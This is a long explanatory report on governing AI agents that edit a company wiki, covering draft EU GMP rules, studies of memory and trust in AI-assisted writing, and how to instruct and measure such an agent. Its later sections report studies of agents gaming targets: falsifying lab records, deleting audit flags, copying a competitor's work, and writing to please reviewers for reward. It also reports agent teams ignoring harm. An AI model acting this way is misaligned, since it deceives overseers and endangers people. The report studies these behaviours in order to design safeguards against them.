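European regulators are revising their rules on records and signatures in medicine manufacturing. Annex 11 covers computer systems, and a new Annex 22 would cover AI. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors drafted both with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of regulators.

The draft of Annex 11 published by PIC/S would require systems to record who changed something and when, along with the old and new values, and to prompt the user for a reason. Nobody could edit this audit trail. To sign a record, a person would have to log in again, and if anyone later changed a signed record, it would have to "clearly appear as unsigned". The requirement has no exception for small changes.

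According to the draft, reading every entry in an audit trail may not be effective. It recommends focusing on the riskiest changes, checking the reasons for them, and using reviewers who weren't directly involved. However, the audit-trail requirement refers to "manual user interactions", which may not cover an agent working on its own. A company that adapts this requirement should explicitly include agents.

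PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* is stricter about AI and excludes large language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, trained staff must make sure the output is suitable. If a company relies on a human reviewer instead of testing a model thoroughly, it should monitor the reviewer's performance as it would for any other manual job. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output.

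Neither Annex 11 nor Annex 22 was final in the latest dated accounts. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. Drapeau found no final Annex 22 as of 11 August, and the inspectors then planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Companies should treat both as drafts until the Commission publishes final versions.

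The exclusion of language models may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether safeguards could allow their use. One question for the experts was how much human oversight a company would still need with such safeguards.

Some related rules are already binding. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that since 16 July 2026, EU makers of veterinary medicines have had to follow new regulations that include an annex on computer systems and data integrity. In the United States, the FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production and used an AI agent for work such as writing procedures, an authorised person from its quality unit would have to review and clear the output.

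### What an ordinary company could borrow

A bad refund rule doesn't endanger patients, so the retailer can ignore most of these requirements. It should still keep every old version, which wikis generally do anyway. It should also record what each sign-off means, which only requires Priya to choose "reviewed" or "approved" from a menu.

If every changed page were labelled unsigned, eighty agent edits a week would leave almost every page with that label almost all the time, and clerks would stop noticing it. The retailer would have to reduce the number of edits before using the label. It could also replace the label with a line such as "Changed since Priya approved it on 3 March", with a link to the approved version.

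Logging in again before each sign-off might take 20 seconds. That adds up to less than three minutes a week for the eight consequential edits, but nearly half an hour for all eighty. The retailer could reasonably require the extra login only for payment and safety rules.

Having a second person review the same edits is the most expensive idea to borrow. If staff time costs £25 an hour, reading and signing the eight consequential edits would cost about £375 over 26 weeks, and Priya would catch about three errors, at roughly £125 each. A second reviewer would cost another £375 but could find only the errors Priya had missed. Even if that person also caught 80% of those, they would find an average of 0.6 errors in six months, at about £630 each. That is still less than £1,800, but two people comparing the same sentences will often overlook the same things, so the true cost per error is probably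 higher.

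## How mixed authorship affects colleagues' memory and trust

When the finance director asks where the £500 limit came from, Priya will probably answer from memory before opening the page's history. Experiments suggest her answer will be less reliable if an AI helped with the page. Her colleagues may also trust her less if they find out it did.

### What people remember a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could remember which ideas and sentences were their own. They asked 184 adults in the UK and the US to suggest five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, in all four combinations.

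About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea, and written the sentence, on their own or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study was about memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
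|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and guessing would give 50%. People who wrote a sentence about the chatbot's idea therefore usually remembered the idea as their own. The reverse mistake was less common. When the chatbot wrote up a participant's idea, the participant credited the chatbot with the idea about 36% of the time. People seem to have assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea, perhaps because they saw the sentence again but not the idea.

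Participants' confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. Those who had written about a chatbot's idea rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and the rating was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, participants overestimated their total scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so someone who got 50 answers right about ideas would typically have guessed 56.

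Suppose Priya had asked a chatbot how to reduce refund fraud, liked its suggestion that duty managers approve large refunds, and written the sentence herself. She could later tell the finance director in good faith that the rule was her idea, and he would assume that someone who knew the shops had thought of it. If she had thought of the rule and an agent had written the sentence, she might instead credit the AI, and colleagues might drop a rule she had good reasons for.

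The experiment used brief ideas about general problems, and participants had no chat history to consult. Priya would probably remember a rule she had argued about for a month better than a keyword about plastic waste. The participants also made every final decision themselves. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember less when an AI makes decisions on its own, as Policy Tidier does, but they haven't tested this.

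A company that asks staff months later which parts of a page came from AI should therefore expect some honest people to answer wrongly. Software that records the source of each passage as people work would avoid this problem, at least for the wording.

### Signing text that doesn't feel like one's own

People may also fail to credit an AI even when they remember that it did the writing. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used AI to produce personal texts. Participants didn't consider themselves the text's owners or authors, but they also didn't publicly name the AI as its author. Tailoring the text to the participant's style didn't change this.

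Participants were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed was human. Tom might likewise leave the agent's name off the refund page because he thinks of it as a tool, without meaning to hide anything.

These participants lacked *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is "mine". *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes this feeling from legal ownership, and it also differs from being a page's listed owner. Priya could feel that a page is hers when it officially belongs to someone else, or feel no ownership of one of the forty pages with her name on them.

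How people use an AI affects how much ownership they feel over a text. Participants in the ghostwriter studies felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote a text than when it edited theirs, and more when they worked its suggestions in by hand than when the software inserted them. Writing a longer prompt also increased people's sense of ownership, at least for short stories.

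*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites research by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than of practical texts such as emails. A refund policy is closer to an email than a poem, so the effect on a page owner may be smaller than in experiments that use stories.

### Fourteen teams with shared agents

These experiments mostly involve one person and one AI. In a shared document, colleagues also have to decide who an agent belongs to and who can act on its suggestions. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) reports a study in which 30 people in 14 teams used a prototype editor for a week, most of them on their own writing projects. Anyone could create an agent by filling in a profile of its role and skills, and could edit or use a teammate's agent. The agents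 replied in comments, and a person had to accept a suggestion before the text changed.

The teams created 39 agents, and people treated each agent's profile as belonging to its creator. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people updated a profile only 11 times, and the profile's creator made ten of those updates. Some participants said they wanted their agent to stay as they had set it up. One thought of a teammate's agents as more or less the teammate.

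Team members shared the agents' output much more freely. They accepted 136 suggestions from replies to human comments, and 48 of these were replies to a teammate's comment. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion became a job anyone on the team could do.

Participants generally wanted to decide when the agents worked, and they set only seven of 67 saved tasks to run automatically. Agents left 376 comments while carrying out tasks, but people accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that an agent had started. Several participants found the number of comments overwhelming. Others disliked the idea of an agent working while they were away.

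Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the teams fitted agents into their existing habits of authorship and control instead of treating the agents as team members. That is reassuring for a company whose agents only make suggestions. But the participants were mainly academics and students who already knew each other, and a week is a short time for habits to change.

The prototype's design also protected those habits. The researchers kept the agents from editing text directly because earlier studies had shown that people can take an edit as criticism. Policy Tidier has no such restriction. Tom might hesitate before rewriting Priya's sentence himself, or might at least mention the change to her, but he can ask an agent to tidy forty pages without thinking about whose sentences they contain. The field study doesn't show how teams behave when that happens.

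### Trust in a colleague who used AI

If Tom tells Priya that an agent did the tidying, she will probably trust him a little less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it. Trust dropped in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Some of the situations involved supervisors and subordinates. AZ Big Media reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned he or she had used AI for grading.

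Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust, but trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Tom therefore has a reason to keep quiet about using AI if he thinks nobody will find out, but he is better off disclosing it if the edit history will reveal it anyway. An automatic label would spare him the choice, though it may still reduce colleagues' trust in him. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers say it is unclear whether this effect will fade as AI use becomes more common.

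The share of a text attributed to AI also affects trust in its writer. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the supposed writers of short texts. The researchers then told participants that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked for new ratings. A model had in fact written all the texts, so differences in quality couldn't explain the results. The higher the stated share, the more the ratings fell for trustworthiness, competence and three other qualities.

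Trust fell most for personal writing such as thank-you letters. Readers were divided about the texts most like a wiki page, which were an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a tutorial for new equipment. In 83 comments they gave reasons for thinking worse of the author, most often doubts about the author's knowledge or credibility. In 72 they gave reasons why their opinion had stayed the same or improved, for instance that the AI had only assisted or had made the text clearer. Ten of those 72 comments came from people who had been told that the text contained no AI writing.

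These experiments measure reactions to strangers or imagined people. Priya has worked with Tom for years, and she may care more about whether he read the pages than about which tool he used. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft workers and included an open question about good and bad practice when a colleague shares work done with AI. The workers mostly described their colleagues' duties in terms of reading the work rather than which tool they used.

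| What respondents brought up | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read and check the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the recipient to do the skipped work | 18.9% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Special disclosure is unnecessary, or people should be using AI anyway | 5.0% |

The shares reflect what respondents thought to mention, so many who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. Microsoft sells AI tools, and its staff may be unusually comfortable with them. Even so, respondents brought up checking about five times as often as disclosure. Some were especially annoyed by a note asking them to verify AI-generated content, because they felt the sender was handing them an unfinished job. One wrote that after receiving careless AI work, they would be wary of anything else the sender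 sent them.

A loss of trust is sometimes appropriate. If Tom read none of the forty pages, Priya should rely on them less, and a label that makes her cautious is useful. To know whether he had checked them, she would need his sign-off as well as the label.

### Trust in the page itself

Readers don't always trust a document less when they learn that AI worked on it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed three kinds of research abstract to 69 people with a background in machine learning or computing. Some readers knew how each abstract had been written, and others had to guess. The researchers measured trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

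| Kind of abstract | Trust when readers knew | Trust when readers had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by a model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The middle row, which is closest to what happened on Priya's page, shows the largest gain from disclosure. Disclosure made almost no difference for abstracts written entirely by a model. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if uncertainty itself makes readers wary. Readers who had to guess were right about 36% of the time, little better than the 33% expected by chance. They also rated AI involvement as likely for all three kinds of abstract, including those written by humans.

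*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes related research in which the trust penalty appeared when people believed that some texts came from AI and others didn't. Most company wikis now contain both kinds of text. If agent edits aren't labeled, a clerk misled by one page may start to doubt the pages that people wrote carefully.

A detailed AI label can lower readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers trusted articles with a one-line AI disclosure about as much as articles with none (10.4 and 10.3 on the study's scale). A detailed disclosure made no real difference for political news, but it lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2. This mildly supports showing clerks only the short label on the refund page.

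Authorship labels can change how people edit a text as well as what they say about it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revising research abstracts made far fewer edits when they knew a human had written the original. Those who were willing to use AI also edited less when they knew the source was AI. If the refund page shows only Priya's name, colleagues may leave an agent's sentence alone because they think she wrote it. The experiment didn't test policy pages, but its results are another reason not to record agent edits under a person's name.

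### The argument that a log can't restore accountability

Better records seem the obvious answer to faulty memories and doubtful readers. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, argue that for some work the records will never be enough. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who work together keep an informal shared record of who contributed what, in their memories, conversations and drafts.
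2. That record supports accountability because colleagues *witnessed* the contributions. They could recognise something as a person's judgement, challenge it, and expect that person to defend it.
3. Someone who develops an idea in conversation with an agent may never settle which parts are their own. Imteyaz and colleagues cite the memory experiment as evidence.
4. Agents also reword and combine people's contributions before colleagues see them, so colleagues respond to the agent's version.
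5. A log can show what the agent received and produced. It can't show an act of judgement that nobody clearly made.

They call the result *contribution dissolution*. Suppose Priya wants only duty managers to approve large refunds, because they are trained to spot fraud. A store manager wants any manager to be able to approve them, because customers are waiting. Each tells the agent, which writes "A manager should normally approve refunds over £500." Both skim the sentence and accept it. The log contains their messages, the agent's draft and both approvals. But if the finance director asks who decided that any manager could approve large refunds, there is no true answer, because neither of them gave way and nobody weighed the risk of fraud against customers' waiting time.

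To make the point, the researchers planned an exercise for a workshop in October 2026. Groups of four or five would get a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with an agent. They would have 30 minutes to answer four questions:

- Who had the original idea for the report's central framing?
- Whose position won when two collaborators disagreed?
- Which contributions survived the agent's rewording, and which disappeared?
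- Who should be accountable if the central claim is wrong?

In the workshop proposal, the organisers predict, but have not shown, that the log will provide no definitive answers. They would also write the materials themselves, so they could easily produce a log that fails. It would be more convincing to use records from a real project and compare the groups' answers with what the people involved wrote at the time.

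### Where a record is enough

Imteyaz and colleagues accept that documentation works when human and agent contributions stay separate, as when an agent checks grammar or reformats a page. Some of their questions are also easier to answer than others. Comparing drafts can often show which contributions survived, and one Reactant user traced a puzzling passage to a vague instruction. A log can't settle who should be accountable, though that isn't its purpose.

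For many pages, it hardly matters who had the idea. If the £500 limit on the refund page matches the finance minutes, a clerk can rely on it even if nobody remembers who typed it. Knowing who had the idea matters much more when a page depends on somebody's reasoning.

| Content | How to check it | Is a record enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number for the fraud team | Ring it | Yes, and often no history is needed |
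| A command in a runbook | Run it on a test system | Usually |
| The £500 limit | Compare it with the finance decision | Yes, if the decision is on file |
| Why only duty managers can approve large refunds | Ask someone who can defend the reason | Only if somebody wrote the reason down |
| A policy that an agent combined from managers' conflicting views | Ask the managers what they agreed | No, if they never agreed anything |

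A single page can mix facts with judgements. If a sentence sets a refund limit and names an approver, anyone with access to the minutes can verify the limit, but the choice of approver is a judgement about fraud, staffing and queues.

Even for judgements, someone can make the missing decision later. In the example of the two managers, the log shows that they wanted different things and that no discussion followed. The retailer can bring them together, have one of them or the finance director decide, and record the reason. That wouldn't reveal who decided in June, but from then on somebody could defend the rule. It would have been better still if the two managers had settled their disagreement before the agent wrote anything.

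People also lost track of whose idea was whose long before they used agents. Zindulka and colleagues cite older studies in which people working in groups unknowingly claimed each other's ideas. Agents probably make this more common, but the shared memory that Imteyaz and colleagues want to protect was never very accurate.

### Why an owner might stop looking after a page

An owner's formal duties don't depend on her feelings, but how well she carries them out might. If the refund page no longer feels like Priya's work, she may be slower to correct it and less inclined to argue for its rules. The evidence covers only part of that chain:

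| Link | Measured or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People feel less ownership of a text when an AI writes more of it | Measured | Writing experiments in which participants used the AI themselves |
| People who feel less ownership of something are less likely to act on it | Measured, but for personal goals | *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) |
| Priya feels less ownership after someone else's agent rewrites her page | Inferred | She neither asked for the rewrite nor took part in it, unlike the people in the experiments |
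| She then checks, corrects or defends the page less | Inferred | The experiments on goals and writing didn't follow page owners |

In the research on goals, people felt less ownership of goals that a model had written for them, and those who felt less ownership were less likely to start acting on their goals. But goals are personal, whereas maintaining the refund page is part of Priya's job. She may correct it promptly because her manager expects her to, even if she cares little about its wording.

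An unwanted rewrite could even have the opposite effect and make Priya watch her page more closely. The teams in the field study were similarly protective of the agents they had created. She may also be glad to have less to do, since an agent that updates phone numbers on all forty pages leaves her more time for the few rules she cares about.

If the retailer wants owners to stay attached to their pages, the writing experiments suggest letting them do some of the work. Priya would probably feel more ownership if she told the agent what to change and worked in its suggestions herself than if she found the new version already published. *Optimized but Unowned* also cites research on workplace messages in which a sense of control reduced the loss of ownership, so being able to refuse an edit might help keep her interested in the page. But approving eighty edits a week is unlikely to feel much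 like authorship, and involving owners in this way probably works only for the pages and passages that matter most.

The difference may show when somebody challenges a rule. Suppose a store manager complains that waiting for the duty manager is holding up the queue. If Priya worked out the rule herself, she can explain that it is meant to prevent fraud and perhaps suggest training a second approver. If she only accepted an agent's wording, she may not know why the rule is there, and it is easiest for her to agree to drop it.

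## What the agent should be told to do and how to measure it

Tom's tidy-up would look like a success on most dashboards. Policy Tidier updated forty pages in one run, gave each a new date and shortened the text. No owner rejected a change, but only because nobody asked the owners about the changes. If an administrator keeps adjusting the agent's instructions to improve those figures, the retailer will get more edits like the one on the refund page.

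The retailer wants pages that are correct and that somebody can explain. Checking this is slow, so companies tend to count something easier. This becomes a problem when an agent can raise the count without improving the page. It may do so because its instructions mention the target, because an administrator kept the version that scored best, or because the model's developer trained it on a similar measure.

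### How often agents game a measure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with the rules. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model decided, without evidence, that the other 25 records contained data-entry errors, and overwrote the lab results in them. Other agents deleted audit flags or created dummy files to get past a check.

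Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The rates ranged from 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). Softer wording helped only a little. Across 473 pairs of runs, models broke the rules 159 times when told to make sure they met the target and 139 times when the prompt only presented the target as desirable.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one test that is closer to office work. Agents had to produce documents for a client and pass a quality review, and the review logs showed where to find a competitor's finished version. Claude Opus 5.5 never exploited this, while GPT-6 Astra did in 55% of runs and Claude Fable 5.1 did in all of them. Fable 5.1 averaged only 46% across all ten categories, so a model's overall rate may be a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular job.

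Some newer models do much better. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If all 2,080 edits to Priya's pages in six months offered a chance to cheat, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 17 dishonest edits, and 4.1% about 85. Most edits offer no such chance, so the real numbers should be far lower.

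These tests deliberately tempt agents, so they can't show how often an ordinary maintenance agent games its targets. Pressure can also make agents careless without any planted shortcut. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated customer-service agents that each had their own compensation limit but shared a cap on the total they could pay each customer. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger performance pressure, they paid out more and checked the customer's payment history less often.

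### Five easy measures and better ones

Counting the pages an agent updates rewards unnecessary edits. Suppose three of the forty pages contain an error. An agent that rewrites every page scores 40, while one that corrects only the three errors scores 3. The extra rewrites also put the agent's name on wording that Priya and her colleagues wrote, and give page owners more to review. A better measure would count the errors that a person confirms the agent corrected, and subtract edits to sentences that had nothing wrong with them. Vendors' figures have a similar weakness. Atlassian credits agents with saving its customers more than 200,000 hours in February, but that figure doesn't show whether the resulting pages were right.

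The *date of the last edit* is informative only if somebody looked at the content. An agent judged on that date can change a comma on every page each month. A clerk will then think the refund rule is current, and Priya may assume the page needs no attention. The wiki should keep a separate "last checked" date, with the checker's name and the source they used. Opening the finance minutes shouldn't count as a check; the agent should have to quote the line that supports the rule. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that satisfy procedural requirements without genuinely using what their tools return.

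*Readability scores* favour short words and short sentences. A common one, the Flesch score, rises as text gets easier:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

With "£500" read out as "five hundred pounds", the refund sentence scores as follows:

| Sentence | Flesch score |
|---|---|
| "Refunds over £500 need approval from the duty manager." | 50 |
| "Refunds over £500 should have a manager's approval." | 53 |
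| "Ask a manager about big refunds." | 60 |

The score rises as the rewrite removes the rule, and Priya is left owning a sentence that reads well but no longer contains her decisions. A better test is to give clerks a few cases, such as a £1,800 refund with only a stockroom manager present, and count how many they decide correctly before and after the rewrite.

Measuring an agent by the *share of edits approved* affects how it describes its work. Priya will probably approve "Minor wording change to match the style guide" faster than "Any manager could now approve refunds over £500", although she needs the second description. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem that arose while Anthropic was training a model in February. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers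 to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training.

An approval obtained this way can make Priya answerable for a rule she never meant to accept. A month later, the retailer could show owners a sample of the edits they accepted, with the old and new sentences but no summary, and count how many they would still accept. It should also count how many substantive changes the agent flagged. Refusals shouldn't lower the agent's score, because that would discourage it from proposing unwelcome corrections.

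*Reader clicks* are higher for pages that attract attention, including pages so confusing that people have to return to them. An agent judged on clicks might split the refund policy into five pages and archive the instructions for a gas leak because nobody has needed them for years. The owners would lose their say over which pages matter. Agents can also add to the traffic, although Atlassian's analytics can separate their views from people's. For the refund page, the retailer should instead check a sample of large refunds and count how many had the duty manager's approval.

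Agents could game these better measures too. If the retailer rewards corrected errors, an agent has a reason to count matters of taste as errors. A person should therefore do the counting and use several measures together. The agent's instructions shouldn't mention the targets.

### Permissions, instructions and measures

A company can control an agent through permissions, written instructions and measurement. Permissions are limits in the software that apply whatever the model decides. Written instructions depend on how the model interprets them. In Confluence, for example, space-level instructions can make the same agent behave differently in a marketing space and an engineering one. Measurement works more slowly, by affecting which models and instructions people keep, or what a developer rewards in training.

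Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but their effect varies by model. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 58.9%, and reminding it to do its own work raised its score from 74.9% to 79.6%. A company that relies on instructions therefore has to test them again whenever the model changes.

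Permissions are more dependable for controlling access to information. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, one agent asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. When the researchers had the software send the employee's permissions with the request, no restricted information got through in 20 new runs.

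Meaning was harder to protect. In a simulated sales team, a finance manager said they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount. As agents passed this through summaries and customer records, they could end up recording the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. After a repair to the workflow, 3 of 20 new runs still went wrong. Access settings can't fully prevent an agent from changing "the duty manager" to "a manager" if it has permission to edit the sentence.

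| Requirement | Permission | Instruction | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the requester | The wiki takes the name from the login token and rejects edits without one | Not needed | Share of named requesters who recognise the request |
| Leave ownership fields alone | The agent can't write to the owner, verifier or approval fields | A brief reminder | Not needed |
| Prefer the smallest sufficient edit | A limit on length, which is crude | The main method, with examples | Words changed beyond what the correction needed |
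| Flag changes of substance | The wiki holds edits to marked passages for the owner | The main method for everything else | Share of planted rule changes that the agent flags |
| Ask the owner when sources conflict | The wiki won't publish while a question is open | The main method | Share of planted conflicts that the agent reports |

The last requirement needs an explicit warning about seniority. Ma and colleagues had agents investigate an incident that somebody wrongly blamed on a vendor. The agents repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer evidence records when the claim came from the vice-president. If a director's comment conflicts with the finance minutes, Policy Tidier should show Priya both.

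Some of a model's bad habits begin in training, over which the retailer has little influence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes, and the model came to strongly pursue high scores, even by harmful means. The retailer can't inspect a vendor's training tasks, but it can test a new model on pages with a few planted errors and conflicts before letting it edit the real ones.

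### When several agents share the work

A large tidy-up might involve a team of agents, each responsible for a few pages. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

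In one of their tasks, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With two older models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

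The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found a problem, their agents more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Across all the models, the single agent had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task. That advantage fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

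Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. A written safety specification also helped somewhat, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they didn't check more often. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy, and a similar one worked when teams wrote consulting proposals.

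The finding probably transfers to wiki pages that depend on each other. Suppose one agent edits the refund page while another changes the definition of "duty manager". Each page could be fine by itself, and neither agent would have a reason to read the two together, as a clerk does. A lead agent could check both pages against a short list of rules that the edits must preserve. Ma and colleagues' discount example suggests that the risk isn't limited to Claude, because it occurred with all ten models they tested, which came from several companies.

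Other parts of the study apply less well to documents. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents two deliberately conflicting goals, and a lead agent could run the program to check whether patients were harmed. A wiki has no equivalent test, and many of its pages have little to do with each other. The remedies are also only meant to make a team as good as a single agent, and a single agent removed "duty" in June. A lead agent may be worth having for batches of related pages, but the retailer still needs better instructions and a person who is accountable for the result.

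### New instructions for Policy Tidier

Tom asked for the pages to be kept "short and consistent". GitLab's *AI agent instruction files for documentation* warns against guidance that vague, such as "Write concisely". It recommends specific instructions, examples wherever the agent has to use judgement, and a test in a new conversation after each change. GitLab also generates its agents' writing rules from the style guide that people use, so that the two continue to match.

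A replacement for Policy Tidier's instructions could be this short:

1. Find and correct errors. If a page is correct, leave it unchanged and report that.
2. Change only the words needed for the correction. Don't reword a sentence to shorten it or to match another page.
3. Treat amounts, dates, conditions and job titles as part of a rule, along with words such as "must", "need" and "should". For example, "a manager" is not a shorter way to write "the duty manager".
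4. If an edit would change what somebody has to do, or who can do it, send it to the page owner as a separate proposal headed "Changes a rule". Include the old and new sentences. Do the same if you are unsure.
5. If sources disagree, leave the rule as it is, quote both sources and ask the owner. Don't choose the newer, more common or more senior one yourself.
6. Don't change the owner, verifier or approval fields, and don't edit a page only to renew its date.
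7. In the edit summary, state the error, the correction and any effect on the rule, and quote the source. If you found no source, write "No source found". Don't try to persuade the reviewer.
8. List any page or source you couldn't open.

The retailer can test these instructions by running them 20 times on the pages as they stood before June. If the agent keeps the word "duty" every time, that is encouraging, but an agent that dropped it in 14% of runs would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The refund sentence should therefore also be among the passages that the wiki holds for Priya.

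### An audit of rewritten pages

Every three months, the retailer could take a random sample of 20 pages that agents have rewritten, using the platform's own list of edits. An auditor who had no part in those edits would ask each owner to state the current rule from memory and explain the reason for it. Then the auditor would try to identify the requester, source and approver from the page's history alone. With the fuller history entry proposed earlier, the refund page might give these results:

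| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | Priya: "The duty manager approves refunds over £500." | Doesn't match the page |
| Why is it the rule? | Priya: "Duty managers are trained to spot fraud." | She can defend her version |
| Who requested the edit? | Tom | Identified |
| Which source supports it? | The style guide, which doesn't cover the change from "need" to "should" | Partly identified |
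| Who approved it? | "None" | Recorded, but nobody approved it |

The mismatch in the first row would have exposed the mistake even if the history had been empty. The retailer should report the counts separately, because an average could hide that nobody approves anything. Small samples give only rough figures. If 13 of 20 owners state their rule correctly, the true share is probably between 43% and 82%.

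If each page takes 15 minutes of the owner's time and 30 of the auditor's, a 20-page audit takes 15 hours. At £25 an hour, each audit costs £375. Four audits a year cost £1,500, slightly less than the one bad refund.

An agent could do some of the searching. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure, and it found all 44. When they required it to cite evidence in a set format, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to a real step in the record. When they simply asked for a written report, only 42 of 87 did. Another model following the same format found only 18 of the 44, so the choice of model still matters. A person should check the findings, since a citation can point to a real step that doesn't support the claim.

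The audit will miss rare mistakes. If 2% of rewritten pages contain a bad rule, a sample of 20 has a one-in-three chance of including one. Edits made through a person's login won't be on the platform's list. An owner's answer can also match a page whose rule finance abandoned last year, so the auditor should compare a few pages with their original sources. If managers use the results to judge owners, the owners may start rehearsing, and the audit would become another measure that is easy to game.

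### Whether strict rules leave pages out of date

The main objection to these rules is that an agent that keeps stopping to ask questions will leave errors in place when owners ignore them, which would defeat the purpose of regular upkeep.

Whether to wait depends on the kind of edit. Publishing at once makes sense if

days of delay × daily cost of the old text > chance of a bad edit × cost of a bad edit

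Suppose the fraud team's phone number changes, the old number wastes £20 of staff time a day, and the document's owner would take five days to reply. Waiting for the reply would cost £100. If 2% of the agent's edits are wrong and a wrong number would cost £200, publishing at once has an expected cost of £4, so the agent should correct the number without waiting.

Now suppose finance raises the refund limit to £750, and leaving the old limit on the page costs £5 a day in needless approvals. A bad edit could cost £1,800, which at the same 2% chance averages £36, or about a week of those approvals. The agent should therefore wait up to a week for Priya, then take the question to her manager. In the meantime, the wiki can show clerks a notice that the page doesn't match the finance minutes.

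The June edit didn't correct any outdated information. Priya's sentence was still right, so the retailer would have lost nothing by leaving it alone.
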